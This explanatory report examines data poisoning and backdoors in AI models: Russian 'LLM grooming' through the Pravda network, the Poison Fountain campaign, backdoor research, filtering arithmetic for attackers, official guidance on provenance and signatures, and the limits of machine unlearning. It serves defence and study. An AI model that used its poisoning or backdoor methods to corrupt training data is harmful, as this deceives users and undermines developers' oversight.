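The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material, much of it in translation. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably aimed mainly at AI systems, not human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Some writers call this tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming".

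A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested whether the tactic was working. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, and that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. As evidence of intent, they quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who had told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The quotation shows that at least one propagandist had the idea, but not that the network's operators built it to influence AI.

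NewsGuard's researchers prompted each chatbot about 15 false stories in three styles, which they called innocent, leading and malign. According to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, 33.55% of the 450 responses repeated the story, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% gave no answer. Because a third of the prompts were malign, the 33.55% figure does not show how often an ordinary question produced a false answer.

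#### Search or training

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because the claim was in its training data, in which case the poison may have changed the model's parameters. It can also find the claim through live web search, which adds the web page to the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged. Only the first case can be decision rule poisoning, because the term requires a change to the model itself. NewsGuard's test could not distinguish between the two cases, and Sadeghi and Blachez wrote about both search results and web crawlers.

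Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that search and scarce sources explain most of what happened. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known claims that major media had debunked, and five concerned details that appeared only on Pravda sites.

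Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 answered NewsGuard's questions, 20 answered the questions about obscure details, and none answered the questions about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda sites because of "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. They argue that if grooming had worked, citations would have appeared across all kinds of question.

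That last inference is weaker than it looks, because poisoned training data would also have most effect on obscure topics. Errors should therefore concentrate in data voids whether they came from search or training. A propagandist could also target such gaps deliberately, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming this way. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out, but they think such a campaign would focus on obscure topics more than the Pravda sites do.

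The citations are better evidence for search, since they link to web pages. However, only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited Pravda to support it. The other 17 must have another explanation, such as a different website, a guess by the chatbot, or something it learned in training. Gemini supported false claims at the highest rate, 13.5%, but almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. *Additional methodological details appendix for “LLMs grooming or data voids?”* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) explains that all four chatbots could search the web and decided when to do so, so the audit did not isolate the effect of training either.

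The gap between 33% and 5% is partly due to different methods. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions and requested a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources with links, which may have encouraged the chatbots to check the claim. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for publishing neither all its prompts nor its scoring rules. They also accuse it of confusing claims the chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. NewsGuard did count debunked claims separately, so this criticism is about how it sorted individual answers, which outsiders cannot check without the rules. Alyukov and colleagues' smaller study asked each of its 13 questions 32 times, so its 416 answers cover very few topics.

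Researchers could tell whether the claims come from web search or training by asking the same questions with search switched off. They could also ask about stories that appeared after a model's training data was collected, because the model could know these only through search. The best test would compare a model trained on the Pravda articles with one trained without them, but only a developer could easily do that. The two audits establish that chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, but not that the network has changed a model's parameters.

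### From a website to a training set

Text on a website can poison a language model only if a crawler collects it, the developer's filters keep it and the developer trains on it. Many laboratory experiments skip the collection and filtering. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, for instance, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors with very small shares of poison, but they added the poisoned documents directly to a finished collection of web text. They say they assume only that the poison gets into the training data at random positions.

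In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf and colleagues conclude that planted text can survive realistic processing of a web crawl. This makes poisoning through public websites more than a theoretical worry, but it does not show that anyone has successfully poisoned a commercial model this way. Their measurements of shifts in product preferences also don't account for text lost to filters.

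The share of an attacker's text that survives filtering determines how much the attacker has to publish. If one token in 50 survives, the attacker would have to publish about 50 million tokens to get one million into a training set. Developers' filters differ and change over time, so a survival rate for one pipeline may not hold for another.

If the Pravda network's 3.6 million articles averaged 500 tokens each, they would total 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012% of a training set of 15 trillion. If one article in ten survived filtering, the share would fall to 0.0012%, close to the smallest amount that Graf and colleagues tested. The article length, training set size and survival rate are all assumptions. Removing duplicates could cut the total much further, because the network mostly translates and republishes existing material. On an obscure subject, though, the remaining articles could still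 make up much of the available text.

Propaganda can also spread to sites that developers value more highly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* documents Wikipedia contributors who used Pravda sites as sources. Wikipedia is often used as training data, so an edited article might carry a false claim past filters that would exclude the original site. This is evidence of a possible route into training data, but the effect on any model is unknown.

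#### Poison Fountain

The Poison Fountain campaign, which began in January 2026, asks website owners to help feed faulty material to the crawlers that collect training data. The organisers, who reportedly include employees of major US AI companies, regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and announced that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems".

Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported no effect on any model, and noted that it was unclear how many sites would take part or how easily AI companies could filter the material out. The article appeared about a week after Poison Fountain launched, too soon for the material to have gone through a full cycle of collection and training. Any later effect would also be hard to attribute to the project, because the poison reportedly consists of faulty code,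 and the web already contains a great deal of code with unintentional errors.

### Microsoft's reports of November 2026

Two Microsoft publications from the same week in November 2026 could easily be mistaken for reports of real attacks. One concerned Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor in an AI agent through small changes to the model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as a demonstration by researchers. The agent misbehaves only when a trigger appears, so Lazarus is not trigger-free poisoning.

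Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues published the other report, *Trained to betray* (2026), a day later. It concerns poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters. Microsoft classifies the report as research and summarises it as a discussion of how such files "can" lead to malicious activity. The summary mentions no victim, attacker or date. The subtitle refers to attacks that "hijack coding agents", and one topic label is "threat intelligence", a term that security companies often use for observed attacks. Neither establishes that an attack took place, so the report is best treated as evidence of what an attacker could do, not as a record of an incident.

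### What practitioners report

Most surveys ask about awareness and worry, so they are a poor way to find incidents that companies have kept quiet. In an early and widely cited study, Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations and found that poisoning was the attack that concerned them most. They also found that most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. The ranking shows what companies feared, which may depend on which attacks had been in the news, and does not measure how often attacks happened. The sample is also too small to represent industry as a whole.

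*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as an inspiration. It also cites Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 practitioners and found little awareness of security and privacy threats because companies prioritised making their products work. Another study it reviews found that staff at small companies often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems. People who confuse the two may misreport an incident or fail to recognise one.

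Kakkad and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals for the industry half of their work. They recruited them through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for their university's alumni. Both methods attract people already interested in the subject. The survey took ten minutes and covered attacks on machine learning in general, not only poisoning.

The main finding was that people with a background in cybersecurity were more likely to be concerned about such attacks, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. The *p*-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real connection, were 0.017 for security education and 0.035 for security work, both below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the researchers ran six such tests, which makes a chance result more likely. A strict correction divides the threshold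 by six, to about 0.008, and neither result meets it.

Only one of the six results does, with a *p*-value of 0.001, and the paper is inconsistent about what it means. In the table it appears to belong to work experience in privacy, but in the text Kakkad and colleagues link concern to education in privacy, not work experience.

In the academic half of the study, by contrast, students at Carnegie Mellon University tried two security puzzles that involved poisoning a training set, and then rated them as a way to learn. Despite its title, the study therefore does not compare how industry and academia rate the danger of poisoning. It is more useful as evidence that security training may affect who worries about attacks, and that puzzles can interest students in them. Neither half estimates how often poisoning happens.

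### Why few confirmed cases are weak evidence

An attack becomes a confirmed case only after somebody notices the misbehaviour, traces it to tampering, finds evidence of intent and publishes the findings, and any of these steps can fail. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls detecting a poisoned language model "inherently challenging", because a model with a backdoor behaves normally almost all the time. Targeted poisoning without a trigger poses much the same problem. Even the audit designed for task-level poisoning missed about half the poisoned models in its main test. Banerjee adds that poisoned training examples may leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final model".

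Limited disclosure also makes it harder to learn about incidents. ByteDance confirmed its case about two months after the dismissal, when rumours were already circulating. The public knows about the four attempts on Gmail because a Google employee chose to describe them in a blog post.

Suppose owners notice 30% of attacks, trace 20% of those to tampering, establish intent in half of the traced cases and publish 30% of the results. The chance that any one attack becomes a confirmed public case is then

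$$0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.009,$$

or about 1%. If each attack has a chance $c$ of confirmation, independently of the others, the probability of no confirmed cases after $N$ attacks is $(1-c)^N$. With $c$ at 1%, a hundred successful attacks would leave no confirmed case 37% of the time. Even 300 would do so about 5% of the time. If half of all attacks came to light, by contrast, ten attacks would go entirely unconfirmed only about once in a thousand times. The same silence is strong evidence in a world with good detection and weak evidence in one without it.

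None of this shows that hidden attacks are common. Attackers may have little reason to poison a model when easier methods work. A propagandist who wants chatbots to repeat a story can publish it where live search will find it, without waiting months for a training run whose data filters may remove it. The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against indiscriminate poisoning of popular products, which users would probably notice, than against a slight bias towards one brand.

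## Official guidance, prevention and recovery

Poisoning is hard to detect in a finished model, so official guidance focuses on controlling what goes into a model and who can change it. Most measures come from ordinary computer security. They can detect changes made to a file after a certain point, but not poisoning that was already there.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash. Levine and Feizi used a simpler hash to divide up images, and it lacks this protection. It only adds up pixel values, so anyone could brighten one pixel, darken another by the same amount and keep the same sum.

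Suppose the owner of the toy filter records a cryptographic hash of its 18 training examples. If an attacker later adds the false item with a score of 22, the examples will no longer match the hash, and the owner can stop before training. But if the attacker added the item before the owner calculated the hash, the check will not detect it.

Users also need the right hash to compare with. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys. The publisher keeps a private key $k$ secret and gives everyone the matching public key. To sign a file $F$, the publisher calculates its hash $H(F)$ and then

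$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(H(F)).$$

*Sentry* (2025) describes a procedure for verifying models and data sets. The user recalculates the hash of the downloaded file and uses the public key to verify the signature. Verification succeeds only if somebody with the private key signed exactly that hash.

A valid signature does not show that a model's training was free of tampering. A developer who trained a model on poisoned data, knowingly or not, can still sign it. Google (2025) therefore says that users can trust a signed model only on the assumption that "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

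Google (2023) argued that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a tampered model would either fail verification or be traceable to its signer. This is true for an altered copy of EleutherAI's own file. But the fake "EleuterAI" account could have signed its model with its own key, and a user who missed the misspelling in the account name might also miss it in the signer's name. A download program that accepts only keys on an approved list would be safer.

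### Protecting data and training

The first thing to record is each piece of data's provenance, or where it came from. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guide recommends a signed, append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but cannot change old ones. Anyone who revises the data signs the new version. If the owner later finds a poisoned example, the ledger shows who supplied it and what else came from the same source.

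The owner checks the database's certificate before each training run. The NSA guide advises aborting the run and auditing the whole database if the check fails. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests entering hashes of the training data in an append-only log before training starts, which would stop a developer from changing the record afterwards.

Data from outside needs a review before use. Some large image collections are only lists of web links, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. According to the NSA guide, about $1,000 is often enough to buy effective control of such a collection, and $60 was enough for one. If the curator publishes a hash for every item, users can discard anything that has changed since, though they will also lose some harmless pictures that a website has resized.

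Hashes help less with Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots at known times. An attacker can make a malicious edit just before a snapshot, so the first version anyone hashes already contains the edit. The guide cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

A general web crawl has no curator and no original version to hash. For this kind of data, the NSA guide recommends consensus, such as accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This hinders an attacker who controls one website, but the Pravda network might pass the check because it republishes its material across many sites. Developers would have to count independent sources instead, which is harder to automate. The guide also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data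 for now if they cannot check it. A company fine-tuning a model on its own records can follow that advice, but developers of large language models depend on web text.

Clean data is little help if somebody tampers with the training job, as ByteDance alleges its intern did. The usual precautions are to limit who can start or change a job, and to record every change to code, settings and data in a log that the people running the job cannot edit. An auditor could then, in principle, repeat the run and compare hashes, but Vassilev and colleagues note that training involves randomness, so two untampered runs may produce different parameters and therefore unrelated hashes. They describe attacks through the training code as hard to mitigate, and call robustness to this kind of supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

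### Protecting the finished model

Developers can sign a model as soon as training ends. Google recommends verifying the signature when someone uploads the model to a hub, chooses it for an application or trains it further. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) points out that without signatures, users of a model hub have no indication that an uploaded model is the one its developers meant to produce.

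*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds that current cryptographic methods cannot efficiently link a model to its training data. OpenSSF has published a format for model signatures and describes adding training data sources as a future step. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* covers signed credentials for data sets as well as models. Even with signed records of the training data, a user would know only which data the developer claims to have used.

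The original model's signature often can't verify the file that users run. Many people run quantised models, which store each parameter in fewer bits to save memory. Quantising a model changes the file's hash, and a third party usually does it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) explains that a dishonest third party can plant a backdoor during the conversion and validly sign the result, because no signature connects the converted file to the original.

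The paper proposes a signed list of everything that went into the conversion, so that anyone can repeat the conversion. In a pilot, the researchers reproduced a published 16-bit file bit for bit from the developer's checkpoint. The method works only if repeating an untampered conversion always gives an identical file. It can show which importance matrix (a table that guides the compression) the converter used, but not whether that matrix was benign.

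A hash of the file on disk won't reveal a bit that flips in memory, so the owner has to keep checking the loaded copy while the model runs. With hourly checks, a fault could affect answers for almost an hour. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit faults much sooner.

### Testing groups and tasks separately

None of these checks measures what the model has learned, so the owner also has to test its answers. Overall accuracy is a weighted average. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the inputs and the model's accuracy on it is $a_g$, then

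$$A = \sum_g w_g a_g.$$

Suppose a model is 95% accurate on every group, and an attacker makes it answer wrongly on every input from a group that makes up 1% of the data. Overall accuracy falls to 0.99 × 95% = 94.05%. On a test set of 2,000 inputs, that is 19 fewer correct answers, and the original model's number of correct answers would differ by at least that much between two random test sets of that size about one time in six. But the test set contains 20 inputs from the group, and the model goes from about 19 correct answers on them to none, so anyone who checked the group separately would see the problem at once.

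Smaller changes are harder to interpret because they can occur by chance. If the owner tests 100 groups with 20 inputs each, and the model is 95% accurate on all of them, there is about an 80% chance that it will get 16 or fewer right in at least one group. To check a low score, the owner can test more examples from that group or compare the score with an earlier model's.

The owner must also test the right groups. Jagielski and colleagues did the most damage to groups that a program had found in the data, so testing only familiar categories such as race and gender could miss the worst cases. Clustering the test data gives more groups to check. For a language model, the equivalent is testing each kind of task and reading the outputs for recurring content. The attacks in PoisonForge barely changed scores on general benchmarks. Even tests this detailed will probably miss an attack on a single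 input.

The NSA guide treats slow changes in performance as probable drift, meaning that the world has changed since training, and abrupt changes as a more likely sign of an attack. This rule of thumb could mislead here. Indiscriminate poisoning may well cause an abrupt fall, but a gradual attack would look like drift, and targeted poisoning may not show up in average performance at all.

### What the official documents require

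The main official documents differ most in their legal force:

| Document | Intended for | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | Voluntary | Published March 2025 |
| NSA guide | Organisations that use AI, including US federal agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure | Recommended | Published May 2025 |
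| Article 15 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems under the Act | Binding | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The NIST taxonomy is mainly a survey of attacks and defences. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and suggest access controls, data checks and provenance records to reduce the risk. They also recommend treating a model as untrusted and designing the application so that a bad output can do only limited harm, which helps even if nobody has detected the poisoning.

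The NSA guide has much more detail on handling data, including signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages agencies and companies to review it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The article uses "model poisoning" to mean manipulating pre-trained components used in training, so altering a finished model would fall under the general requirement. It is less clear whether a company's own intern would count as a third party.

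Article 15 requires solutions that suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", but it doesn't specify how much poisoning a system must withstand. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article itself doesn't require separate figures for each group.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the new dates cover that article. It will apply from December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

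Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Article 55 sets separate requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses them.

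### Which measures have experimental support

Hashes and signatures use well-studied cryptography, and there is little doubt that they detect altered files. Ledgers, access controls and logs are sensible precautions, but they come from general security practice rather than poisoning experiments, and it is hard to say how many attacks they would prevent.

Researchers have tested data filters, partition-and-vote training and error-correcting memory, and each works within limits. The official advice sometimes omits those limits. The NSA guide recommends anomaly detection to remove poisoned examples before training, which assumes that the examples look unusual. The well-written mathematics examples described earlier got past most filters. The guide also recommends combining several distinct models, on the grounds that poison may affect only some of them. This is reasonable if the models learn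 from separate data, as in partition-and-vote training, but models trained on the same poisoned data could all learn the same wrong answer.

Its advice to add clean data needs a similar condition. If an attacker has targeted a small group, the owner needs more clean examples of that group, because other examples may not correct the model's answers for that group.

### Returning to an earlier model and retraining

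Once an owner finds poisoning, the quickest repair is usually to restore an earlier version of the model. This works only if the owner knows roughly when the tampering began and has a version saved before then. If the poison was in the first data set or the downloaded base model, every saved version is poisoned too. The restored model also lacks everything learned since it was saved, so a spam filter from last month may miss this month's spam.

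Retraining from a trusted snapshot of the data removes the poison's influence completely if the snapshot and the starting model are clean, but it is expensive for a large model. Partition-and-vote training reduces the cost if the poison is confined to a few parts of the data, because the owner can retrain only the models trained on those parts.

Owners often won't have a snapshot they trust, so they will have to find and remove the poisoned examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, a technique that traces a known failure back to the training examples that caused it. Removing only some of the poisoned examples may not be enough. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, then removed 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained, but the harmful effects remained. In a training set of 50,000, this would leave 100 of 500 manipulated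 examples, or 0.2% of the data, which is twice the share that Shafahi and colleagues used in their attack on a CIFAR-10 network.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training examples without full retraining. It developed largely from privacy law, which can give people the right to have their data deleted. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods under favourable conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

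In one experiment, they poisoned an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 to lower its general accuracy. These are the results for three of the methods after ten passes through the data:

| Poisoned images | Accuracy before unlearning | Continued training on the remaining data | SCRUB | Last layers retrained from scratch | Full retraining without the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.7% | 87.7% | 85.5% | 49.9% | 89.2% |
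| 1,000 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 85.5% | 50.7% | 89.2% |
| 1,250 | 69.6% | 86.7% | 84.2% | 43.3% | 89.2% |

Continuing to train on clean data did best, recovering between 80% and 87% of the lost accuracy, so "fails" in the paper's title is a harsh description of this result. SCRUB, which uses the old model as a teacher for the new one, also recovered a good deal of accuracy. The paper's claim that SCRUB "completely fails" against indiscriminate poisoning is hard to reconcile with these figures.

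Targeted poisoning was harder to remove. Pawelczyk and colleagues attacked the image classifier with Witches' Brew, and none of the eight methods matched full retraining. After continued training, the attack typically still worked, though overall accuracy stayed competitive. This is unsurprising, since clean examples hardly conflict with a wrong answer about a single photograph. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the unwanted examples, reduced targeted poisoning in the image classifier. But it lowered accuracy to 10% in the indiscriminate test, no better than guessing, and didn't help similarly in GPT-2, a small language model.

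The usual test of unlearning, membership inference, would have missed much of this. It tries to detect whether a model trained on a particular example, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a more sensitive test. They selected 1.5% of the training examples, added a faint random pattern to each, and recorded the patterns. After unlearning, they measured how strongly the model's responses still correlated with those patterns. A model that had never trained on them would show no correlation on average. None of the methods removed the traces completely in every setting.

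The researchers offer two explanations. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of clean examples, so a small amount of computation may not be enough to move them back. They may also move the parameters in a direction that clean data cannot correct. A training step of length $d$ at an angle $\phi$ to the required direction makes progress of only $d\cos\phi$, which is zero at a right angle. In a simple linear model, the steps from clean data were almost at right angles to the required direction. The evidence for both explanations comes from linear and logistic regression, so it is only suggestive for whole neural networks.

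Other studies report more mixed results. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) reported that unlearning could reduce the effect of flipped labels, although no method could adequately reverse 10,000 of them. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, again assumed that the owner knew which examples were poisoned. One method balanced accuracy well with removing the effect of flipped labels, while another could no longer maintain accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Across the benchmark, success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting, which broadly agrees with Pawelczyk and colleagues.

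The most encouraging results concern backdoors. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a BadNets backdoor when the owner had identified only 10% of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) modified this method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. A few poisoned examples are enough to find what the model should forget, probably because they all share a trigger. Poisoned examples without a trigger may have no shared feature.

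*Delta-Influence* (2024) instead uses influence functions, which estimate how individual training examples affect a model. Its experiments include the Witches' Brew attack, so they are more relevant to trigger-free poisoning. Owners should test any repaired model on the inputs that exposed the attack and on similar ones, because average accuracy could recover while the planted error remains.
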